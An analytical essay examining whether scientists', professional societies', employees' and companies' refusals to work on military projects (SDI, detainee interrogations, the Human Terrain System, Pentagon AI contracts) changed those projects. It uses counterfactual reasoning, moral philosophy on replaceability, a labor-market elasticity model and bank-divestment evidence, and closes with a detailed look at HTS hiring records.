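# Did professional societies' refusals to support military projects change outcomes?

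## What was refused, and what would count as a changed outcome

Armed forces depend on scientists and other specialists, some of whom have publicly declined to help. Here, a refusal means a public decision not to take part in a military project, or a call on colleagues not to. In the United States, physicists have turned down money for missile defense, anthropologists have objected to an Army program that placed social scientists with combat units, psychiatrists and psychologists have told colleagues to stay out of interrogation rooms, and staff at AI companies have resigned over Pentagon contracts. Some of these refusals came from professional societies, which are membership bodies of a discipline, such as the American Anthropological Association. Others came from individuals, employees or company managers.

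One view is that refusals altered the projects. Steve Nadis subtitled "After the Boycott", his 1988 article in the activist magazine *Science for the People*, "How scientists are stopping SDI". SDI, the Strategic Defense Initiative, was the missile defense research program that President Reagan announced in 1983 and that critics called Star Wars. A rival view is that refusals only changed who did the work. *Are the American Psychological Association's Detainee Interrogation Policies Ethical and Effective?* (Pope, 2011) quotes a 2006 press report in which Pentagon officials said they would try to use only psychologists, and no psychiatrists, to advise interrogators at places like Guantánamo Bay. A little over two weeks earlier, the American Psychiatric Association had voted to discourage its members from doing that work.

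Neither item proves much by itself. The magazine backed the boycott, so it had a motive to say the boycott was succeeding, and the statement of what officials would try to do doesn't show whom they later posted to Guantánamo. Both answers can also be true of one project, since it could find new staff easily and still lose support in Congress.

### What a society can withhold

A professional society publishes journals, runs conferences and writes codes of ethics. It does not employ its members, and in most fields people can work without belonging to it. So it cannot itself withhold labor, the most obvious thing to refuse the military. It can ask members to stay away from military projects, and if enough of them do, the military has to pay more, accept less suitable people or recruit from another field.

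Experts can also withhold advice, but they then lose the chance to be heard. Advisers who give unwelcome advice can lose that chance too. J. Robert Oppenheimer was the US government's leading technical adviser on nuclear weapons policy for five years after World War II, and his career as an adviser ended in 1954, after he had recommended against developing thermonuclear bombs, as von Hippel (2024) recounts in *Not just Oppenheimer*.

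Endorsement matters most where a project needs votes. The scientists and engineers who refused SDI money made this argument in a pledge that the American Physical Society has reprinted. They wrote that individual researchers who took part would lend their institutions' names to the program at a time when its backers wanted prestigious institutions involved to help win over Congress. The signers hoped for a legitimacy effect, meaning a change in political support for a project because respected experts reject it, regardless of who staffs it. Counting unfilled research posts would therefore capture only part of what they were trying to do.

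Taking away a license to practice would be the strongest sanction, since the person could no longer do the job legally. Physicists, anthropologists and AI researchers don't need a license, but psychologists and physicians do, and in the United States state boards issue it. Under the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2010), the association can expel a member and notify other bodies of the expulsion. The state board then decides whether the psychologist loses the license.

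A society can also withhold a more modest resource that it does own, its channels for reaching members. In March 2007 the board of the Society for Applied Anthropology voted not to carry a military job advertisement on the society's web page. Hume and Neely (2007), in *Public and Applied Anthropology*, add that the board was almost equally divided, so a headline saying that a whole discipline refused something can be misleading.

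### Five kinds of refusal

The kinds differ in whom they bind and in what happens to someone who ignores them.

Some societies issued non-binding statements, with no penalty for ignoring them. When the American Anthropological Association (2007) expressed its disapproval of the Human Terrain System (HTS), the Army program that placed social scientists with combat units in Iraq and Afghanistan from 2007 to 2014, its board invoked a code of ethics that the association had stopped enforcing twelve years earlier. The association's *Final Report of the Commission to Review the AAA Statements on Ethics* gives the reasons. No complaint had ever reached the last stage of the procedure, and the association had never punished anyone. Proper hearings would have cost more than it could afford. It had never asked members to subscribe to the code, and non-members had agreed to nothing. Under its *Principles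 of Professional Responsibility*, the association still does not judge complaints. The American Psychiatric Association's position of May 2006, which *Psychiatric News* described in *Psychologists Adopt Resolution Updating Position on Torture*, also carried no penalty.

A society's enforceable rule is a prohibition that the society can back with a sanction, usually expulsion. Very few prohibitions meet this definition. The most likely candidate is the American Psychological Association's *Resolution to Amend the 2006 and 2013 Council Resolutions* (2015), which bars psychologists from conducting, supervising, attending or otherwise assisting national security interrogations. But the resolution bases the ban on Principle A of the ethics code, the duty to take care to do no harm, and under the code, general principles, unlike the enforceable standards, "should not form the basis for imposing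 sanctions". In August 2015, therefore, the association had no penalty for breaking the ban, and it would not have one unless it wrote the ban into the standards.

A pledge is a refusal that binds only the individuals who sign it. The SDI signers promised not to solicit or accept the program's funds, and they urged others to join. Only a signer's own colleagues police such a promise. Its effects are harder still to study, because the people most willing to sign may be those who would never have applied for the money, in which case the pledge does not reduce the number of applicants.

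A university's policy is more effective because the university signs the research contracts. If it declines military money, its professors cannot bring that money in, whatever their own views. Some German universities have such rules, called civil clauses. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025) is a defense of keeping public research civilian, written after the European Commission released its ReArm Europe plan. But a civil clause applies only to the university that has it, so the same grant can go to a university without one.

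The remaining kind of refusal comes from employees or from a company. Employees can argue or quit, but managers decide what the company sells, so a staff protest affects the military only if managers give way or too few staff remain to do the work. A company that refuses withholds the product itself, and the effect then depends on whether a rival will supply a good enough substitute. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) covers both. Google employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and again in 2026 against a contract for classified work. Anthropic, as a company, refused contract language that would let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. Employees also act alone. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports one such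 resignation from October 2026.

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI came close to joining the AI disputes. Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, writes that its leaders promised a poll of members in February 2026, and a statement if the members backed one, but that neither appeared. This is a disappointed campaigner's account. The AI refusals on record came from staff and from a company rather than from a society.

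Protesting how a weapon is used is different from refusing to work on it. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 68 other members of the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory petitioned President Truman against using the atomic bomb, as Gronlund (2023) describes in *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*. They had already done the work and were not withdrawing from it, so the table below omits the petition. The table does include a one-day research stoppage that scientists planned for 28 universities in March 1969, which Mental Floss describes in *Kurt Vonnegut and the Day Scientists Went on Strike*.

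| Date | Who refused | Kind of refusal | Project | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1969 | Scientists at a number of universities | Refusal by employees, for one day | Military research in general | Mental Floss |
| From 1985 | Science and engineering faculty | Pledge by individuals | Strategic Defense Initiative | American Physical Society |
| May 2006 | American Psychiatric Association | Society's non-binding statement | Interrogation of detainees | Psychiatric News |
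| March 2007 | Board of the Society for Applied Anthropology | Society's non-binding decision not to carry a job advertisement | Human Terrain System | Hume and Neely |
| October 2007 | Board of the American Anthropological Association | Society's non-binding statement | Human Terrain System | American Anthropological Association |
| August 2015 | Council of the American Psychological Association | Society's prohibition, without a sanction when adopted | National security interrogations | American Psychological Association |
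| 2018 | Google employees | Refusal by employees | Project Maven | Nolan |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Refusal by a company | "All lawful purposes" terms for military use of its models | Nolan |
| Spring 2026 | Google employees | Refusal by employees | Google's contract for classified military use of its Gemini models | Nolan |
| October 2026 | Sofia Liguori, an engineer at Google DeepMind | Refusal by an employee | Google's military contracts | Biddle |
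| Various | Universities with civil clauses | University's policy | Military research in general | *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* |

### A ladder of outcomes

"Did it work?" is too coarse a question for cases this different. A ladder with seven rungs allows a finer answer:

1. Cancellation. The government ends the project and nothing else takes over its task.
2. Delay. The project reaches the same point later than it otherwise would have.
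3. Higher cost or lower quality. The project pays more for its experts, or gets worse work from the ones it can find.
4. Changed terms. The work goes on under new limits, such as a contract clause that excludes certain uses.
5. Changed law or policy. A legislature, a ministry or a military command adopts a rule that reaches beyond the one project.
6. Changed staffing only. Other people, professions or firms fill the refused posts or contracts, and the work stays as it was.
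7. No change. The project carries on with the staff and suppliers it would have had anyway.

The order is rough. A new law can outlast any delay and do more good or harm than a cancellation, and one refusal can fit several levels.

The rungs describe what happens to the project, not to the supplier. If a company drops a contract and a competitor picks it up, the employees who protested have got their employer to withdraw, but the project may have changed only in who works on it. News reports often confuse these two outcomes.

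In practice, the hardest outcomes to tell apart are lower quality and changed staffing only. A roster can show that psychologists replaced psychiatrists, or that one firm's engineers replaced another's. But to conclude that *only* the staffing changed, one also has to know that the replacements did the job about as well, and militaries seldom publish measurements of that.

Retaliation against the refuser does not count as a changed outcome. After Anthropic's refusal, the Defense Department designated the company a supply chain risk, and in September 2026 a federal appeals court let the designation stand, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The designation is a serious consequence for Anthropic, but it does not show whether the military's use of AI changed, because a government can punish a supplier whether or not it has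 found a replacement.

Outcomes can also be reversed. After the Maven protest, Google published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, but Nolan notes that it removed that commitment in February 2025. An assessment of the protest's outcome made in 2019 would therefore differ from one made in 2026.

### The counterfactual

Every rung, including "no change", compares what happened to the project with what would have happened had nobody refused, which is called the counterfactual. "Later" means later than the project would otherwise have finished, and "no change" means it went as it would have anyway. If Y₁ is the actual outcome and Y₀ is the counterfactual one, the effect of the refusal is Y₁ − Y₀, but we can observe only Y₁.

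Suppose a weapon takes six years to build after a group of physicists walks out. If it would have taken four years with them, the walkout delayed the project by two years. If a flawed design would have stretched the work to six years anyway, the walkout caused no delay. The public record of those six years looks the same in both cases.

A program that ends after a refusal did not necessarily end because of it. Military programs often end because wars wind down, budgets shrink or the technology disappoints. The Army closed HTS seven years after the anthropologists' statement, and by then American troops had left Iraq. Refusals and program failures also often have the same causes. An unpopular war leads scholars to protest and legislators to cut funding. The SDI signers refused partly because they thought the program had "dubious scientific validity", and if they were right, SDI would have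 run into trouble whether or not they signed. Experts tend to refuse projects they consider bad, and bad projects fail more often than good ones, so even a strong pattern of failure after refusal would be weak evidence that refusing works.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that a refusal failed because the program survived. The program may have been smaller, slower or staffed by worse people than it would otherwise have been. Officials who expect a fight may also never propose a project, leaving no record for historians to find. According to Mental Floss, it is unclear how comprehensive the 1969 stoppage was. If hardly anyone stopped working, the fact that military research continued doesn't show what a widespread stoppage would have done.

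Nobody can observe Y₀, the outcome without the refusal, but it can be narrowed down. The outcome of a project that met no refusal can stand in for it if the two projects were similar beforehand. Counts of applications or contracts over several years can show whether a drop began before or after the refusal. Internal government papers can show which reasons officials gave one another when they made the decision. Those papers deserve more weight than later statements from either side, since officials tend to understate the protesters' influence and protesters tend to overstate it.

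## What theory predicts when some experts withdraw

Scientists who take military jobs they dislike commonly defend the choice by saying that somebody else would do the work anyway. Politicians use the same defense, and Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* opens with an example from July 2002, when Tony Blair, then the British prime minister, defended arms exports by saying that otherwise someone else would supply the arms. The argument is contentious as a moral excuse, but it also makes the factual prediction that a refusal changes only who works on a project.

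The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the argument in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). His example is a scientist who works on chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he declines. Glover thinks this is hard to rebut for anyone who judges acts by their consequences, yet it would excuse almost anything, even working as a hired killer, since someone else can always be found to take the job.

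Glover's main answer is that the scientist has counted only one consequence of refusing. Refusing also frees the scientist to do more useful research, makes weapons work slightly less respectable among colleagues if the refusal is on principle, and lets the scientist campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. Glover concedes that side effects sometimes favor taking the job, for instance when the scientist has a large family, no other job offers and little standing in the field. People would have noticed a refusal by Bertrand Russell, but they don't notice most refusals. By that reasoning, a professional society could achieve more by objecting than a typical member could, because it is better known than most of its members, even though it has no labor of its own to withhold.

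A common reply to the argument that someone else would take the job is to ask what would happen if every scientist reasoned this way. Glover, following David Lyons, doubts that this helps. A full description of the scientist's choice includes the equally qualified person waiting for the job, so asking about everyone gives the same answer as asking about one scientist. A professional society is better placed than an individual because it can put the question to a whole discipline at once, and its members could act on a proposal that they all refuse.

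### Replacements, thresholds and conscience

An expert who refuses military work may be replaced by someone who does the job worse. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, measures a worker's effect as the difference between what she does and what her replacement would do. If Sophie would save ten lives a week at a charity and the next applicant would save nine, she saves one life a week by taking the job. Similarly, when an expert refuses to work at a weapons laboratory, the laboratory loses the difference in ability between the refuser and the next candidate, plus the time it spends hiring. That loss may be close to nothing for routine programming, but could be most of the project in a specialty with a dozen practitioners.

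But a refusal can also speed a project up if the replacement is more committed to the work. The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, invented George, a chemist who needs work and opposes chemical warfare. An older colleague offers him a post in a chemical warfare laboratory and warns that if he declines, it will go to a man with no scruples who will probably push the research harder. If the colleague is right, George's refusal speeds up the research. MacAskill gives the real case of Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran munitions factories for the Nazis less efficiently than another manager would have and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. But Schindler was in charge, and a junior chemist on a supervised team has much less room to slow the work. Glover also warns that someone who fakes effort at work for years may find it hard to stay honest in the rest of his life.

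Another reply is that many small refusals add up. Glover imagines 100 bandits who each take one bean from each of 100 villagers' plates. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but together the bandits take everyone's lunch, and Glover holds each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the harm. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, rejects this division because a member's share of what a group did is not the difference that member made. He instead calculates the expected effect of each act. Suppose a butcher orders a crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but each has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens, so the expected effect of a purchase is one chicken. In general, if n acts together trigger a harm B and nobody knows which act is the trigger, each act carries an expected harm of B/n.

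Refusals affect staffing only if the vacancies stay open. If 300 qualified people apply for 100 posts at a fixed salary, the first 200 refusals leave enough people to fill every post, and the 201st creates the first vacancy. A refuser who doesn't know how many others will refuse has some chance of being number 201 or later, but if refusals never get near 200, that chance is close to zero and so is the expected effect. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, argues that an act can help to bring about a result without itself making the difference. That seems to describe the first 200 refusals if more follow, but if none do, those refusals have no effect on staffing.

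Some reasons for refusing don't depend on results. One is what Glover calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's Nobel lecture: the lie may come into the world, but not through me. Williams, in *Utilitarianism For and Against*, argues that it is absurd to ask a man to set aside the convictions he has built his life on because other people's plans have changed which choice has the best results. He thinks the utilitarian answer in George's case, to take the job, is wrong. Glover responds that keeping one's hands clean can be self-indulgent when other people suffer for it. Nefsky adds that such reasons don't answer someone who asks what good the act will do. If the point is only to express solidarity, holding up a banner would do that just as well.

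This debate is about whether George should refuse, and it doesn't settle what happens to the laboratory. It matters for prediction only because someone who refuses out of conviction will stay away even if the salary rises, while someone who merely finds the work distasteful may come back.

### Supply and demand

In a labor market, the extent of replacement depends on how much more the sponsor has to pay and how many people it still wants at the higher pay, though the philosophers mostly treat replacement as a yes-or-no matter. Economists use elasticities to describe how the supply of labor and the demand for it respond to pay. Let e be the elasticity of supply, so that a 1 percent rise in pay brings in e percent more experts. Let d be the elasticity of demand, so that the same rise leads the sponsor to employ d percent fewer.

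Write w for pay and L for the number of staff. Supply is L = A·w^e and demand is L = B·w^(−d), where A and B are constants that set the scale. Before anyone refuses, pay settles at the level w₀ where the two are equal, which gives

w₀^(e+d) = B/A.

Now a share s of the experts who would have worked on the project withdraws, whatever the pay. Supply shrinks to (1−s)·A·w^e, and the new level of pay, w₁, satisfies

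w₁^(e+d) = B/[(1−s)·A].

Dividing the second equation by the first and taking the root gives the change in pay. Putting that change into the demand equation gives the change in staffing:

- pay: w₁/w₀ = (1−s)^(−1/(e+d))
- staffing: L₁/L₀ = (1−s)^(d/(e+d))

Suppose half the experts withdraw, so s = 0.5. If e = 4 and d = 0.5, staffing falls by about 7 percent and pay rises by about 17 percent. Out of every 100 staff, 50 leave and roughly 43 newcomers replace them. If e is only 0.5 and d stays at 0.5, pay doubles but only about 21 newcomers arrive, so staffing falls by about 29 percent. A high e fits work that people in neighboring fields can pick up quickly, while a low e fits work that takes ten years of training. These values are illustrations, not estimates for any real project.

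| Share who withdraw (s) | Supply elasticity (e) | Demand elasticity (d) | Staffing | Pay | Total payroll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 0.5 | −0.6% | +1% | +0.6% |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2.5% | +5% | +3% |
| 50% | 4 | 0.5 | −7% | +17% | +8% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | −29% | +100% | +41% |

If 5 percent of experts withdraw, even the scarce specialty loses so few people that ordinary turnover would probably hide the loss. The effect of a pledge that only a small minority signed would therefore be hard to detect.

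Glover's scientist is right about staffing in two extreme cases. If e is very large, the sponsor can hire replacements at almost the old salary. If d is zero, the sponsor fills every post whatever it costs, and pay rises by a factor of (1−s)^(−1/e). The personnel list would look the same in both cases, but in the second the refusal has made the project more expensive. So to show that a refusal failed, one has to know what the sponsor paid as well as whether it filled the posts.

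These estimates depend most on the assumption that replacements are as good as the people who left. If each of the 43 newcomers per 100 original staff in the milder case does only 70 percent as much useful work, and the sponsor hires the same number, output falls by about 20 percent instead of 7 percent. If the newcomers are Williams's zealots, output could rise.

The share s counts only people who would otherwise have done the work, so pledge signers who were never going to apply don't add to it. Surveys that ask specialists whether they would refuse also pick up people who would never have applied. MacAskill notes that morally controversial jobs can pay more because fewer people want them, so the starting salary w₀ already reflects the absence of people who quietly avoid the work. A public refusal reduces supply further only if it deters people whom private distaste had not already deterred.

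The prediction also assumes that pay can adjust, but government salary scales are often fixed. With fixed pay and no queue of applicants, a withdrawal by half the experts cuts staffing by 50 percent, though it may not cut staffing at all if there was a long queue, as in the example of 300 applicants. Because universities train more people and workers in other fields retrain, e grows with time, so a refusal that appears to succeed after one year could appear to have failed after six.

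### A test with money instead of labor

Economists have studied replacement closely in finance, where banks and investors have withdrawn from industries they object to. Green and Vallee (2024), in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, examine banks that stopped or limited lending to coal companies. They argue that the effect depends on how elastic the supply of capital is and how sensitive a company's output is to the cost and availability of that capital. These two quantities closely resemble e and d.

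The banks that adopted such policies had provided 60 percent of the coal industry's debt. To separate the effect of their withdrawal from coal's other troubles, Green and Vallee compared companies by how heavily they had relied, before the policies existed, on the banks that later left. A company one standard deviation more exposed to those banks raised 20 percent less debt a year, and there was no statistically detectable shift to the banks that stayed. Coal plants whose owners were more exposed were also more likely to close. The estimated saving was one gigaton of carbon dioxide equivalent in the working paper and 0.62 gigatons in the journal version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*. In 2020 Kevin Ball, the finance chief of Whitehaven Coal, described his company's bank relationships as strong. By 2023 he found it "increasingly difficult being a coal producer to attract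 external funding".

In other cases, withdrawal had little effect. Sachdeva and colleagues (2023), whose work Green and Vallee discuss, studied Operation Choke Point, a US Justice Department campaign that led some banks to drop certain borrowers. Few banks were involved, and the borrowers replaced all the lost credit. Teoh and colleagues (1999) found that the campaign to sell shares in companies tied to apartheid South Africa had a negligible effect on those companies' value. Alperen Gözlügöl, a law professor at the London School of Economics, argues in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Challenge of Credit Substitution* (2026) that borrowers normally replace lost credit and that only a minority of studies find a real credit squeeze. He notes that when Australian banks stopped financing coal, the companies borrowed from Japanese and Chinese lenders. He suspects that coal is a special case because its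 prospects are worsening for every lender.

That objection doesn't refute the coal result, because Green and Vallee compared coal borrowers within the same country and year. A general decline of coal can't by itself explain why the more exposed borrowers borrowed less, though it may well explain why nobody replaced the departing banks. Replacement seems to fail when most suppliers leave and the rest have their own reasons to hold back. A minority of experts refusing to work on a project that other qualified people find attractive looks more like Choke Point than like coal.

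The analogy between experts and lenders is imperfect. Experts should be harder to replace, because physicists differ in what they know, while money is the same from any bank. But a few large banks can remove most of an industry's credit by changing their policies, whereas organizers of a scientists' pledge have to persuade signers one at a time. Even a formal policy may not change behavior. Haushalter and colleagues (2023) found no evidence that banks which had promised to stop financing mountaintop coal mining actually lent less to the companies concerned. It is therefore worth checking whether experts actually withheld their work before asking whether their refusal had an effect.

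### Effects that bypass the labor market

A refusal can matter even if the sponsor fills every post at the old salary. The most familiar way is by undermining the project's legitimacy, as the SDI signers hoped to do. This effect would show up as a budget cut or a lost vote while hiring stays normal. Speeches and committee reports that cite the refusers are weak evidence of it, since a legislator who already opposed the project will quote anyone who helps the case against it. Stronger evidence would be a former supporter who changed sides and gave the refusal as a reason, or private memos in which officials worried about it.

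Experts who refuse usually explain why, and sometimes the explanation changes the decision rather than the refusal itself. If physicists decline to build a weapon because it can't function, and officials drop it after checking the calculation, the physicists could have supplied that information without refusing, perhaps more effectively from inside the program. Evidence of such an effect would include technical analysis in the decision papers or design changes that match the criticism. The effect would also appear in similar projects where experts criticized the design and kept working. Any effect on legitimacy should depend on how many people refused and how eminent they were, whereas a sound calculation from one unknown engineer can be enough to change a design. The comparison with banks fails here because specialists who leave one project and call it unworkable reveal their opinion of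 that project, while Gözlügöl points out that when a bank leaves an entire sector, other lenders learn nothing bad about any particular borrower.

Licensing works by limiting who can replace the experts who withdraw. If a state board will revoke the license of anyone who takes part, higher pay may attract few members of that profession, and e within it drops toward zero. The sponsor can still turn to another profession or rewrite the job so that it no longer needs a license. Evidence of these effects would include complaints, hearings and revocations, or job descriptions that changed soon after the rule did. An absence of disciplinary cases could mean either that everyone obeys the rule or that nobody enforces it. A cluster of departures from the job around the date the penalty took effect would suggest that people were obeying it.

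Sponsors also react to refusals. An army whose university researchers walk out can hire a contractor, train its own officers, or move the work to a government laboratory, and each of these leaves evidence in contract awards, training budgets or new job postings. If the replacement is expensive or slow to build, the refusal hindered the army even though the project continued. A replacement can also weaken later refusals, because once the army has its own staff for the job, it loses less if the universities walk out again.

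The sponsor can also punish the refusers by canceling grants, withdrawing security clearances or excluding a company from future contracts. Punishment may frighten others into staying, which lowers s, or anger them into leaving, which raises it. Punishment alone doesn't show that the refusal hurt the project, but applications and resignations in the following months would show whether the punishment deterred anyone.

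## Program records of the Human Terrain System

HTS is a good case for checking these predictions because congressional committees, Army investigators, contractors and unhappy employees all wrote about it. Their accounts cover whom the program hired, what it spent and when it grew. The main gap is that nobody seems to have published how many anthropologists applied before and after their association objected, so the evidence on recruitment is indirect.

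### What the teams did

On February 7, 2007, the five members of the first Human Terrain Team joined a brigade of the 82nd Airborne Division at a base in Khost province, Afghanistan. *The Human Terrain System* (Sims 2015), published by the US Army War College, describes what such teams did, based on more than 20 interviews. The Khost team did research among the civilians around the base and advised the staff of the brigade, which had about 3,000 soldiers. The Army already had Civil Affairs teams, which assessed and repaired infrastructure, and psychological operations teams, which delivered messages to the population, but neither did sustained research on how local people lived.

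Sims gives an example from Helmand province in the spring of 2011. Ryan Evans, a team member, was crossing a wheat field with a British patrol because the footpaths might have hidden bombs. An angry Afghan man shouted in Pashto that the British had wanted farmers to grow wheat instead of poppy and were now walking through it. The patrol saw a man shouting, but someone in Evans's job would hear information about food, trade and what the neighborhood thought of a farming program.

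Academics held only a few of the posts. According to *Human Terrain at the Crossroads* (Price 2017), a team had five to nine people: a leader, usually a serving or retired officer; one or two academic social scientists; several analysts who gathered information; and one or two data managers.

The Human Terrain System (HTS) grew out of the search for a defense against roadside bombs. Between 2004 and 2006, a Pentagon task force spent $1.2 million on a database of Iraqi social and tribal information that commanders could consult on a laptop. Steve Fondacaro, the Army colonel who oversaw its trial in Iraq, concluded that the information was too coarse and too old, and that brigades needed people who could go out and ask questions. He became the first manager of HTS. Montgomery McFate, a cultural anthropologist, developed many of the ideas behind the program.

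### What the anthropologists did

In November 2005, before HTS existed, the board of the American Anthropological Association authorized a commission on military work, partly because the association had to decide whether its newspaper should carry job announcements from security and intelligence agencies. Two years later, the board decided that HTS was too urgent an issue to wait for the commission's report, which was about to come out.

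On October 31, 2007, the board of the American Anthropological Association gave five reasons for concern about the Human Terrain System (HTS). In a war zone, an anthropologist can't always tell people who she is and what she is doing. Her duties to the brigade may conflict with her duty not to harm the people she studies. Those people can't freely refuse to talk to her when soldiers are present, so their consent means little. Commanders might use what she learns to choose targets. People abroad might also associate all anthropologists with the US military, which would endanger researchers who had nothing to do with HTS.

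The board expressed disapproval of the program, calling it "an unacceptable application of anthropological expertise." It conceded that its commission had not studied HTS systematically and that it was relying on public information and the commission's comments. It concluded that HTS was likely to put anthropologists in breach of the ethics code, but did not find that any had breached it. It did not tell members to stay out of the program or ask the Army to close it.

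Four days later the commission completed its own report, which was much friendlier to military work in general. Its eight members included one anthropologist from the Marine Corps Intelligence Activity and another from Sandia National Laboratories, as well as some firm skeptics. The American Anthropological Association's *Final Report* (2007) neither opposed nor encouraged work with military and intelligence agencies. It recommended that the association counsel members considering such jobs, vet job advertisements and sharpen the ethics code. In *Final report launched*, the anthropology blogger lorenz (2007) took this as a change of side, announcing in his headline that the association "no longer opposes collaboration with CIA and the military". Together, the two documents from that autumn showed that the association disapproved of HTS but had no general objection to working for the Pentagon.

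The commission then studied HTS itself, and in December 2009 it took a harder line than the board had. It objected that military missions determined the research, that the research had no external review, and that it took place in a war, for counterinsurgency and in a potentially coercive setting. The commission wrote that such research "can no longer be considered a legitimate professional exercise of anthropology" (quoted in Inside Higher Ed, 2015). According to the website of the documentary *Human Terrain*, it recommended that the association stress to job seekers that HTS was incompatible with the discipline's ethics. In *Human Terrain Systems Report from the Am. Anth Association*, cmenzies (2009) wrote that HTS was a smaller issue at that year's annual meeting than at earlier ones because most anthropologists seemed to agree that the ethical problems were serious.

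In *Institutional Failure*, Davies (2016) dismisses the 2009 report as not credible and accuses the association's leading critics of HTS of using little primary evidence. He co-wrote a National Defense University study of the teams. Even if the critics were wrong about HTS, anthropologists could still have stayed away from it in large numbers.

The Network of Concerned Anthropologists, a separate group, asked for more than the association did. More than 1,000 anthropologists signed its pledge to avoid counterinsurgency work, according to Roberto González, an anthropologist at San José State University and a leading opponent of HTS, in CounterPunch's *The Rise and Fall of the Human Terrain System* (2015). Most of the signers would probably never have applied to HTS, so the signatures don't show that it lost 1,000 applicants, or even 100.

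The American Anthropological Association could not stop a member from joining HTS. It had stopped enforcing its ethics code years earlier, and it explained that the members' vote at the 2007 meeting to restore old language against secret research was only advice to the board. It had no authority over political scientists or geographers. It could have kept HTS advertisements out of its own newspaper, but the newspaper was a minor source of applicants. Most applicants told recruiters that they had first seen the jobs advertised on websites.

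The American Anthropological Association could still try to persuade anthropologists not to work for the Human Terrain System (HTS), and this may have worked well. Ed Liebow, the association's executive director, told Inside Higher Ed that the debate had convinced "a very large majority of our members" that HTS was not a responsible way for anthropologists to work. He gave no figures, and he was describing his own organization's achievement.

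### Whom the program hired

David Zacharias managed the HTS contract in 2008 and 2009 for BAE Systems, the defense company that recruited for the program. He told Sims that HTS needed both anthropologists and other social scientists, but that anthropologists were harder to find, "so it turned into a social science hunt". This is the most direct testimony that a shortage of anthropologists affected hiring. However, Zacharias took over after the board issued its statement, so he could not compare recruitment before and after. He also had a reason to mention a shortage, since many people blamed his company for the quality of the recruits.

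HTS managers had given BAE a list of the graduate degrees they would accept: anthropology, sociology, social psychology, cultural geography, political science (including international relations) and area studies. They especially wanted people who knew the Middle East or Central Asia. Sims objects to Zacharias's account because the original plan for the teams already called for a "social scientist". On that view, hiring a political scientist was not a sign that the supply of anthropologists had run out.

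Sims is right about the job description, but the program's managers appear to have wanted anthropologists most. The BBC reported in 2007, as quoted in the blog post *Freedom to Make Anything Military* (2007), that Fondacaro was keen to recruit cultural anthropologists because they study how societies make decisions and form attitudes. The program's first social scientist was a cultural anthropologist. Even so, HTS seems to have written the job so that it could manage without them. In the supply equation, a broad list of degrees gives the sponsor a high elasticity of supply, because the recruiter can turn to other disciplines when one holds back.

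Few anthropologists joined. Around 2010, when HTS had more than 400 employees, critics counted fewer than eight with advanced degrees in anthropology. This is weaker evidence of a successful boycott than it appears, because most of the jobs were never meant for academics. With one or two academic social scientists per team, 26 teams needed 26 to 52 of them. Seven anthropologists, if all were in the field, would have filled 13 to 27 percent of those posts, and anthropology was one of six fields on the list. This estimate is rough, and the six fields differ in size, but it suggests that anthropologists were less scarce in the posts open to them than their share of all employees implies, though surely scarcer than Fondacaro had hoped.

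Lack of access to Iraq and Afghanistan also made qualified scholars scarce, regardless of their ethical views. McFate pointed out that both countries had been more or less closed to social science research for about 30 years. Hardly any American scholar of working age could therefore have done recent fieldwork there. A former team member told Sims that HTS sent trainees to the University of Nebraska to learn about Afghanistan from teachers who had last been there in the 1970s. González complains that most of the academics HTS hired had no substantive knowledge of Iraqi or Afghan culture and that very few spoke a local language. He is probably right, but the program would have had much the same trouble even if every anthropologist in America had supported it.

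Applicant screening was poor. BAE earned no bonus for finding better people, and it got the work without competing because it already held a general contract with the Army's Training and Doctrine Command, HTS's parent organization. Asked what credentials a social scientist needed, Zacharias answered, "I don't know and neither did they." Zacharias estimated that about 80 percent of the people who reached an interview got through. Green, who worked in human resources at HTS, writes in *Turnaround* (2015) that in many cases nobody interviewed new employees. HTS could reject recruits only after they had arrived at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, for training.

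In 2008 HTS and its parent command asked a consulting firm, PDRI, to review recruitment. According to Sims, the firm reported in February 2009 that selection varied widely between subcontractors and that some candidates were probably dropping out because the contractor frustrated them. Interviews with people already in training showed that several would have trouble dealing with other cultures, which was central to the job. One social scientist had a much better experience with the subcontractor Alion, which explained the risks and controversies candidly, provided names of people already in the program, and left the recruit more eager to join.

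A shortage of anthropologists can explain why a company hires a political scientist instead, but not why it skips the interview or sends people who are physically unfit for a war zone. The shortage and poor recruiting may have reinforced each other, since a recruiter with more applicants can be more selective. But the Army was demanding teams very fast during the 2007 surge of troops into Iraq, and BAE was new to this kind of work. Those two facts explain most of the bad hiring, even without a shortage of anthropologists.

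Later events support this reading. From mid-2010 a new director, Colonel Sharon Hamilton, tightened the hiring criteria, dismissed more than a dozen employees and made most staff leave after one deployment and reapply if they wanted another. Green reports that the dropout rate in training fell by 61 percent and that by 2013 the program rarely had to fire anyone for misconduct or poor work. He was defending reforms that his own office had a part in, but he adds that the Army Audit Agency confirmed the improvement in 2014. The association had not softened its position, and had issued its harshest report only a few months before Hamilton arrived. If the refusal had been the main cause of poor recruits, better management should not have fixed so much of the problem while the refusal continued.

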